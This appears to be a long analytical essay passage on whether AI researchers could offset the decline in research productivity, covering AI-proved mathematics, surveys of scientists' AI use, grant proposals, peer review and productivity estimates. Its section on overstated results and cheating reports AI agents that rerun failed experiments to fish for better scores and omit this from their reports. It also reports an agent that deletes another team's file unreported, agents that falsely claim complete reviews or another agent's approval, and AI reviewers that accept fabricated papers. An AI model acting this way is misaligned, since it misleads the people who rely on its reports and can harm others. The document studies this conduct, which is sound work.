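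Two other famous conjectures follow from this one. Stein's restriction conjecture concerns how strongly waves from many directions can reinforce one another. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a shape can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. Human progress on these problems was slow. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, and therefore the other two conjectures. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation.

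### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second case concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a million for 20 variables and a billion for 30.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. A cleverer method might lower c, but each extra variable would still multiply the work by a fixed factor. Most experts believed this, and hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems are hard too.

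OpenAI's model found a method that breaks the rule. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the number of steps is:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) replaces c and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and falls to a half only when n reaches 2^256. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the method tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold a puzzle that large, so this algorithm won't speed up any real program. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for related problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

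Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that the two companies reached the result independently.

For OpenAI's two results, 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, gives the dates of the later steps:

| Step | Local smoothing | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
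| Mathematicians pose the problem | 1991 | 1999 |
| OpenAI's model settles it | October 18, 2026 | October 16, 2026 |
| Lean proof complete | October 19 | October 17 |
| OpenAI publishes | October 26 | October 26 |

The longest step after each discovery was the week or so before publication, when OpenAI asked outside experts how to release the results. By October 28, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs that the hypothesis is false.

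### What a machine-checked proof replaces

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Referees can take months or years to check a long paper, and they sometimes miss mistakes.

Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean means what the paper claims. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the statement was correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's. Translating a proof into Lean can also take much longer than a day. On September 18, OpenAI's model wrote a proof that the equations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, make mathematical sense. The Lean version took until October 16. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that some of the hardest steps to translate are ones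 no mathematician would bother to write down, such as that a computer can compare two strings of bits quickly.

Many of the October 6 results had no Lean proof at first. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of them. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics.

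Checking a proof also doesn't make anyone understand the result. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student in 1985 checking every step of a famous manuscript. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. Mathematicians who check a proof with Lean are in the same position, except that they don't have to read the proof.

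### Wasted effort or too little search?

Nobody had to reform a university or a funder to get these results. A critic of institutions could still say that the answers were within reach for years and that people were looking in the wrong places. There is some evidence for this. Someone who spent a decade trying to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis would probably have had little to publish, so few people had a reason to try. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had failed to resolve in 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a straightforward query to a chatbot was enough.

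One of the ten August results started from the point that a 2016 paper by Henry Yuen had reached. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he had always meant to return to the problem. He thinks specialists in two other areas of mathematics probably already knew the model's tricks collectively. Existing AI models could also have solved some of these problems earlier if anyone had asked them to. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two other models solved one of the ten through their ordinary chat interfaces once people asked them to try it. But those people already knew that an AI could solve the problem, which is a large hint.

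The same evidence fits the view that the problems needed more or better search. Yuen had tried an earlier model, GPT 5.5, on his problem about a month before, and it made little progress. Neither model had to satisfy a grant panel, so the difference was more likely in how well they searched. The burden of knowledge would also explain why no single person had combined Yuen's methods with those of the other specialists, since learning a second field takes years.

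Mathematicians also face few of the obstacles that critics blame in other sciences. They don't wait for ethics boards or clinical trials, and many do their best work without a large grant, so avoiding those obstacles can't explain why an AI did better. That leaves subtler institutional causes, such as teaching loads and promotion committees that prefer several safe papers to one long attempt at a famous problem.

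Most of the problems also stayed unsolved, even without institutional obstacles. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October 6 release and got results on 372, or 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of those as fully solved, or about 6 percent of the problems the model tried. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was still open on December 3. Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026)).

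The biggest change was the fall in the cost of failure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each problem with a result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. A funder that backed 4,000 human projects, each taking years, would struggle to justify more than nine in ten of them failing. At a few hundred dollars each, attempts that are unlikely to succeed don't depend on a bold reviewer's approval. These figures exclude the cost of building the model, which a proper measure of research productivity would count as research effort.

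To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary institutions and the amount of search independently. A funder could offer several hundred open problems of similar difficulty to a group of mathematicians and free half the group, chosen by lottery, from teaching, grant applications and promotion reviews for ten years. If institutions are the main obstacle, the freed half should solve far more problems than the others. An AI company could run one model on the same list for one, ten and a hundred hours per problem. It could also let a cautious human panel choose which problems the model may try, while keeping the total computing the same. If the extra hours greatly increase the number of problems solved and the panel makes little difference, the problems mainly needed more search.

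Researchers could make an easier comparison now by counting how many people had seriously worked on each of the 4,000 problems before. If the model did much better on neglected problems than on equally hard ones that experts had attacked for decades, human attention was badly distributed. That wouldn't show whether career incentives were to blame, because there may be too few mathematicians to work on every problem. It would also help to know how much people guided the model, but OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the October 6 proofs.

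### Credit and hiring

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected on September 11 to how AI companies were using their field. Their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems. But the medallists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or enough credit to earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

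Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept some results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proofs run to thousands of pages and are too long for any individual to absorb fully. He is right that people can interpret an AI's proof together, as O'Donnell and Kintali began to do within days. But that was one of the most famous results of the year, and hundreds of others are still unread.

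The dispute is partly about how to measure progress. Research productivity in mathematics has risen enormously when measured by problems solved, but much less so far when measured by ideas that people understand well enough to use. Neither increase will measurably affect economic growth soon.

The argument over credit began three days before the medallists' statement, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on work they haven't published. If mathematicians start hiding their ideas from these tools, or from one another, they will lose some of the tools' benefit.

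OpenAI has since added some review of its own. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the October 6 release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the results of October 26 "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to do this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but said that their involvement shouldn't count as certification. Within weeks, OpenAI had a sort of approval board, as the physicists advising on quantum chromodynamics, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, persuaded it to hold back the AI-written proof for now.

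Universities still have to decide whom to hire. In *How Will We Judge?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects AI to lead to more papers because it makes theorems easier to prove and write up. Even before AI, students and young professors in his field were publishing more, and many of their papers were just good enough for a conference to accept. A hiring committee can use Lean to check which proofs are correct, but not to find out how much of the work a candidate did or understood.

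Counting papers was already a poor way to judge scientists, and it gets worse when AI lets them write a paper in an afternoon. Fortnow repeats the complaint that deans count papers instead of reading them. He recommends guidelines from a group of theorists, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them. This is a sensible response to publication pressure, and departments could have adopted it before AI.

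### Fields where no program can check the answer

A mathematical problem is stated exactly, and a computer alone can check a proof. A model's wrong answers therefore do little harm, even if there are thousands, as long as the proof checker Lean rejects them. In most sciences, checking an answer requires an experiment, and two careful laboratories may get different results from the same experiment, as the Brazilian replication project found.

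About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, roughly the same rate as OpenAI's model. But a failed attempt at a proof costs perhaps a few hundred dollars and harms nobody, while a failed drug can take years of trials and expose patients to harm.

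## Where AI researchers meet the same obstacles or create new ones

An AI researcher that designs a drug avoids some of the obstacles that slow human scientists down, but meets others in exactly the same form. It may also recreate a few:

| Obstacle | Does an AI researcher face it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | No | A company trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies |
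| The wait for a job, a first grant and tenure | No | An AI needs none of them |
| Fear that a failed project will end a career | No | It has no career |
| Clinical trials and other slow experiments | Yes | Patients and cells take as long to respond as before |
| Ethics and biosafety approval | Yes | The rules depend on the experiment, whoever designed it |
| Access to laboratories | Yes | Most experiments still need people and equipment |
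| Funders | Yes | Somebody has to pay for computing and experiments |
| Pressure to report good results | Perhaps | Developers reward models for results that look successful |
| Cautious choice of topics | Perhaps | Models learn from work that people have already approved |
| A crowded literature | Perhaps | Cheaper papers mean more papers |
| Coordination | Perhaps | Agents that share a project have to rely on one another's reports |

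Scientists train for so long mostly because they have to learn a lot of existing knowledge before they can add to it. This "burden of knowledge" is an intrinsic difficulty of research, so if AI speeds up a field by skipping the training, that won't show that institutions were holding the field back.

An AI has no career to protect, but a company or a scientist usually chooses its work, and both have reputations and budgets to think about. A cautious laboratory head could give an AI the same safe projects they would give a postdoc.

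Robots could eventually take over some laboratory work. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual automated laboratories, says that robots can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. He says work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

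### How scientists use AI now

So far, scientists rarely give AI a whole research project. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that requests for start-to-finish research made up 0.4 percent of messages in a study of how scientists use ChatGPT. Most of the evidence therefore concerns people who use AI as an assistant.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Federal requirements took up about seven hours a week of American investigators' time in 2012. If both figures are right, AI already saves its users about as much time as removing those requirements would.

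In one survey of scientists, nearly nine in ten of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying the AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. The survey may overstate how much scientists use AI, because its respondents came from online panels.

Not all of the time saved turns into discoveries, either. About 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent. Amdahl's law predicts this when one part of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't.

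A longer queue of hypotheses could still be useful if scientists can tell which ones to test first. A laboratory that can run five experiments will do better by testing the best five of fifty ideas than by testing the only five it has, but the extra forty-five add nothing if nobody can rank them. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, and that AI might help scientists choose between them (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

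OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), gives a much larger estimate of the time saved. It analysed 580,186 messages from 1,819 scientists who had free access to ChatGPT, and surveyed 251 of them. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research task. If that held for a whole 49-hour week, AI would be saving 44 hours, over six times as much as Codreanu and colleagues found.

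Part of the gap probably arises because the questions were about particular research tasks, and professors also teach and sit in meetings. The participants had also applied for access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so they are likely to be enthusiasts. Even so, 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that about 45 percent said checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. When asked what held their research back, 52 percent chose a lack of time or staff and 44 percent a lack of money.

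Readers of *Nature* were less keen. In a poll by the journal, 25 percent of respondents used AI every day and 34 percent never did, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. More of them thought AI was harming science (31 percent) than helping it (23 percent).

Scientists also use AI most for tasks it already does well, and less for the problems they consider hardest. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's model Claude that found this pattern. This is sensible for each scientist, but it makes hours saved a poor guide to how much AI speeds up science.

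### Grant proposals written with AI

About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Researchers can check the first claim against grant proposals, without relying on self-reports.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained the confidential proposals that two large American universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. They used the text of each proposal to estimate how much AI had contributed to it, then compared the proposal's wording with that of projects the agencies had already funded. The more a scientist used AI, the more the proposal resembled earlier funded work, even among proposals by the same scientist.

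Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that NIH proposals with heavy AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with little. At NIH's 2020 success rate, that would mean about a fifth more grants. The funded projects also led to about 5 percent more papers, but few of these became highly cited. The researchers found none of these effects at the National Science Foundation (NSF), even when they compared only biomedical projects. They suggest that NIH puts more weight on strong preliminary results, or that NSF projects take longer to publish.

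These results are correlations, and comparing proposals by the same scientist doesn't rule out every other explanation. A scientist might use AI for a routine proposal and write a bold one without it. AI may also describe a new idea in familiar phrases, making the proposal look more conventional than the project is. The lack of hit papers is better evidence that the projects themselves were safer, though papers from recent grants have had little time to collect citations.

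NIH has a fixed budget and ranks proposals against one another, so it can't give everyone an extra four points. If all applicants used AI equally well, the advantage would disappear, but the proposals might still be more alike.

AI may not save grant applicants much time in the long run, either. In the simple contest model, only relative effort matters. Suppose AI lets every applicant do two hours of polishing in one. Everyone's effective effort doubles, so their chances stay the same, and another hour of work adds as much expected funding as before. Applicants therefore spend as long applying as they did without AI, and the funder gets more proposals or more polished ones. Applicants would save time only if AI became so good at writing proposals that a scientist's own hours no longer improved them.

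Funders have started to limit applications. NIH found that some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round, many apparently written with AI. Since September 2025, it has allowed each principal investigator six applications a year and refused those substantially developed by AI. The cap prevents the most extreme cases but affects few people, since the median investigator in the 2018 survey submitted only six proposals a year to all funders combined.

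If funders also used AI to review proposals, panels might become more conservative. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not. Newer models may do better, but funders should test them for this before letting them score proposals.

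### Papers and reviews

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI could slow science down. Scientists already publish far more papers than they used to without making faster progress, so a shortage of papers can't be what limits them. Using AI to produce more papers would be like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scientists who rely on AI will understand less of their own work and miss its mistakes.

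Optimists reply that AI can also ease the bottleneck. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems can compare earlier experiments with new hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so design better experiments. Reading is also the most common use of ChatGPT in OpenAI's study. If science is slow because people can't keep up with the literature, a good summary of fifty papers eases the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

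The evidence on crowded fields also suggests that more papers alone would do limited damage. At the rate Chu and Evans found, doubling the number of papers would raise the correlation between one year's ranking of the most-cited papers and the next year's by less than 0.03. But this estimate comes from papers written by people, and a large number of unreliable papers could do more harm.

Checking is the weaker part of the optimists' case. Google DeepMind sells AI tools to scientists, yet its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. ICLR, a large AI conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of them. At four hours per review, that is about 150 years of one person's working time. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts,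 though many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

AI reviewers are easy to fool. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some reviewers questioned a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. In other studies, AI reviewers paid more attention than human experts to technical validity and less to novelty, and their scores changed when someone reworded a paper without altering its content.

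Liu and colleagues built a model of how authors and reviewers might adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory research and papers designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful checking and a quick look at superficial signs of quality. The benefit of each shortcut depends on how many people on the other side take theirs:

authors' gain from writing for acceptance = α + β × (share of quick reviews)

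reviewers' gain from quick reviews = γ + κ × (share of papers written for acceptance)

α and γ are the gains from taking shortcuts when the other side takes none. Suppose both are −1, while β and κ are both 2. Authors then gain from writing for acceptance only if more than half of reviews are quick, and reviewers gain from quick reviews only if more than half of papers are written for acceptance. Under these same rules, the outcome can depend on where the field starts. If both shares start at 30 percent, they shrink towards zero, but if both start at 70 percent, they grow until nobody explores or checks anything.

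AI makes it less work to write papers designed for acceptance, which raises α. If α rises to −0.4, authors gain from writing such papers once a fifth of reviews are quick. A field where 30 percent of papers are written for acceptance and 30 percent of reviews are quick was safe before, but now more of its authors start writing for acceptance while its reviewers are still becoming more careful. The outcome depends on which group changes faster. If the field ends up in the bad state, a small reform may do nothing, because authors gain from exploring only when reviewers check carefully, and reviewers gain from checking only when they have fewer papers to review. A large temporary effort, such as paying for careful reviews for a few years, could have a lasting effect.

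Liu and colleagues' model shows that this could happen, but its numbers are illustrative, not a forecast for any real conference. For it to happen in practice, quick reviews would have to favour conventional papers by a wide margin, and a heavier load would have to make reviewers much less careful. The experiments on AI reviewers give some support to the first condition. The second is plausible, and a conference could test it by randomly assigning reviewers either two papers or six and comparing the two groups.

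### Overstated results and cheating

An AI researcher doesn't need publications to advance a career, but its training can create a similar problem. Developers train it partly by rewarding results that pass a test, and it can learn to pass the test without doing the task. Poor methods spread among laboratories in a similar way in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, even if nobody intends to cheat.

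*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models had to invent a method of training AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent method by human scientists that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Adjusting for the slower speed of its method reduced the figure to 15 percent, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

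Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. By chance alone, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true value. The logs show that both models recognised that picking the best runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol's report didn't mention its own reruns at all.

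Newer models did better but still couldn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Agents also fell short in two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They did all the engineering needed to study two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had written papers on those questions rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and struggled to abandon dead ends. Owen and Bye stress that models are improving very quickly, so these results may soon be out of date.

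Rates of cheating vary enormously between models. Gray Swan, a security company, tested 20 models for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the highest and lowest rates:

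| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates show that cheating isn't an inevitable result of how companies train models. But a research project involves many tasks, so even a low rate can make cheating likely at some point in the project. If a model has an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each task, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. At 4.1 percent, the chance is 98 percent. These figures are probably too high for everyday research, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that give a model an opportunity to cheat.

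Agents also claim to have done work they skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) describes a test in which 12 models had to review sets of files. In 68 percent of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap, so about 55 percent of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted errors almost twice as often as agents that read everything.

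The rate is much lower in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real programming sessions. Zhang counted only severe cases, and many real tasks are shorter than reading a whole collection of files.

People can check an AI researcher more thoroughly than a human one, because an agent can keep a log of everything it does. Owen and Bye could find the repeated training runs because they had such logs. In an audit of AI-written research cited by Liu and colleagues, an auditor who saw only the manuscript was right 54 percent of the time about whether it had hidden flaws. Accuracy rose to 82 percent when the auditor also had the code and records of the work. Journals could require these records for AI-written papers, which would be a much better safeguard than asking reviewers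 to read the manuscript more carefully.

### Copies and teams of agents

A company can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher, but they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose a group of them votes on whether an experiment is sound. If r is the average correlation between their errors, then:

number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a hundred reviewers make unrelated errors, they give a hundred independent opinions. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.1, they give the equivalent of about nine independent opinions, and if it is 0.5, about two. Human scientists share errors too, especially if they trained in the same laboratory, but copies of one model have all had the same training.

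There is little direct evidence of how strongly AI researchers' errors correlate. Using models from different companies should reduce the correlation, but in Epoch AI's test an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both reran failed experiments and overstated the results. The growing similarity between grant proposals may be another sign of shared habits. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's study, about 23 percent of scientists' messages about developing ideas asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. If thousands of scientists ask the same model what to study next, many may get similar answers.

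Some coordination should be easier for teams of agents than for human teams. Copies of the same model don't need to teach one another their field, and they can exchange full records of their work instead of meeting for half an hour a week. But they still have to divide the work, and whichever agent combines the results needs an accurate record of what the others did.

In Tosato's test, agents that had to delegate part of the review to other agents covered more of the files. But when a review remained incomplete, the final report was still misleading in a large majority of cases. Zhang found agents that falsely claimed to have another agent's approval. If an agent divides a project among ten others, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving an undisclosed gap, the combined result has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one. A manager could have a second agent check each part, but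 this helps much less if the checker tends to miss the same things.

One advantage of shared faults is that a developer can correct them in every copy at once. Low statistical power persisted in the social sciences for fifty years, but a company that finds a similar fault in its model can train a new version and replace the old one within months.

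## An estimate of how much of the slowdown AI researchers could avoid

The gain from replacing human researchers with AI ones depends on how much each obstacle reduces output and how much of that loss an AI would avoid. The table gives both for American universities, where most of the evidence comes from. Each factor is the number by which output would be multiplied if the obstacle disappeared, so 1.20 means 20% more output. "Measured" means someone observed the quantity directly, "inferred" means it was calculated from a measurement, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

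| Obstacle | Low factor | High factor | Did it grow during the slowdown? | How much of it an AI escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and paperwork | 1.20 (inferred) | 1.62 (inferred) | Yes, but little since 2005 (inferred) | Half to all (assumed) |
| Cautious panels and short grants | 1.10 (assumed) | 1.42 (inferred) | No clear trend since 1980 (measured) | None to all (assumed) |
| Late independence | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.09 (assumed) | Yes, until about 2008 (measured) | All (inferred) |
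| Fields closed to outsiders | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.29 (inferred) | Unknown | None to all (assumed) |
| Unreliable findings | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.40 (assumed) | No clear trend (measured) | None to half (assumed) |
| Waiting for approvals | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.11 (inferred) | Yes, since the 1970s (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Coordinating teams | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.11 (inferred) | Yes, mostly since 1970 (measured) | Half to all (assumed) |

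The 1.42 is the Howard Hughes investigators' gain in top papers per dollar. The 1.40 assumes that 70 percent of findings would replicate instead of 50 percent, and that output would rise in proportion. Nobody has estimated how much output is lost to crowding in large fields, so the table has no row for it.

The column on what an AI could avoid is the weakest, because that depends on who runs the AI. A company can run one without applying for a grant, but a university laboratory that uses one still has to follow its funder's rules.

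### Combining the losses

The low factors multiply to 1.32 and the high ones to 5.6, but the high figure includes some gains twice. The Howard Hughes result probably includes time saved on applications, so the paperwork factor should cover only other paperwork, which lowers it from 1.62 to 1.46. Bolder panels and more open fields would both help by moving scientists to better problems, so only the larger of those two factors should count. These corrections lower the high figure to 3.9.

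Perfect institutions would therefore offset between 5 and 26 years of decline at universities. Institutions didn't necessarily cause that much of the decline, because only four of the obstacles clearly grew. Even if none of those four existed in the 1930s, they account for only 5 to 21 percent of the 41-fold fall.

An AI researcher would get only part of the benefit. Escaping half of an obstacle is worth the square root of its factor, because the two halves multiply to give the full factor. If every loss and every escape is at the low end of its range, the AI gains a factor of 1.10, which offsets about two years of the fall. At the high end, it gains a factor of 2.97, which offsets 20 years. The middle of every range, with the factors averaged on a logarithmic scale, gives a gain of 1.56, which offsets about eight years, or 12 percent of the fall.

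To see which entries matter most, hold the others at their middle values and move one obstacle's loss and escape from their lowest to their highest:

| Obstacle | Years gained at its lowest | Years gained at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious panels and short grants | 6 | 13 |
| Applications and paperwork | 6 | 12 |
| Unreliable findings | 8 | 11 |
| Coordinating teams | 8 | 10 |
| Late independence | 8 | 9 |

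More speculative figures would change the answer further. If scientists hold back so many good ideas that bolder panels would multiply output by 1.95, and an AI pursued all those ideas, the total would be 19 years. If 58 percent of research is wasted, as a softened version of the 85 percent claim implies, an AI that avoided all the waste would bring the total to 24 years. Any much larger estimate has to rely on self-censorship or wasted studies, and the evidence on the size of both is poor.

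### Three settings

For mathematics and academic software research, the estimate leaves out approvals, as well as unreliable findings where a program can check the answer. It also leaves out applications and paperwork, on the assumption that people in these fields need few large grants. AI companies have already worked on hundreds of problems outside the usual institutions, so an AI should avoid the remaining obstacles completely.

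In laboratory biology, the university factors apply only to the work before and around clinical trials. If that work takes four years of a ten-year project, a large speedup in it produces a much smaller speedup in the whole project.

For industrial research, the estimate allows up to 1.10 for cautious budget committees, which is an assumption, and up to 1.11 for coordination.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High | Years gained (middle) | Equivalent share of the 41-fold fall (middle) |
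|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All university science | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.97 | 8 | 12% |
| Mathematics and software | 1.10 | 1.37 | 1.72 | 6 | 9% |
| Laboratory biology with clinical trials | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 3 | 4% |
| Industrial research | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1 | 2% |

The row for biology gives the speed of a single treatment, not the number of treatments.

The national figure is close to the industrial one because companies do most of the research. If output rose by a factor of 1.56 in a quarter of the country's research and by 1.07 in the rest, total output would rise by about 19 percent. That would offset a little over three years of decline. This assumes that a dollar buys equally useful research everywhere, which probably undervalues basic science.

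### Escaping institutions or adding researchers

People who expect AI to transform science often cite bad institutions as a reason, but most of the gain they expect would come from having far more researchers. Suppose a university replaces 1,000 scientists with 1,000 AI researchers of equal ability. On the middle estimate, escaping bad institutions would make them as productive as 1,560 people, but this is a one-time gain.

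Now suppose instead that AI researchers waste as much of their effort as human researchers do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, thanks to better chips and more efficient software. A budget that pays for 1,000 AI researchers today would then pay for at least 4,000 after one year and 16,000 after two. If output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, each doubling offsets 13 years of decline, so a fourfold increase offsets 26 years.

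If costs fall fourfold each year, an unchanged budget would take just over two years to buy the 18-fold increase in researchers that has been needed to sustain Moore's Law since the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, which assumes spending keeps growing as it has recently, the same increase would take about fifteen months.

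These figures depend on having an AI that can do the job. If one model can't invent a good training method, thousands of copies working together may not be able to either. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced models might need much more computing power, and that companies may use the extra capacity for other things.

Economists could easily confuse the two gains in future statistics, because they usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by human wages. If a laboratory spends the same amount each year on AI labour that keeps getting cheaper, its measured number of researchers stays the same while its output rises. Research productivity will then seem to have recovered, and the recovery will probably be wrongly credited to an institutional change, such as a reform of grant panels. To avoid this, economists would have to count AI labour separately.

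Adding researchers doesn't remove intrinsic difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research done by AI, treats the number of automated researchers like the size of a human population. In standard growth models, a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth because each new idea is harder to find, so the number of AI researchers would have to keep growing.

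### What extra researchers can't speed up

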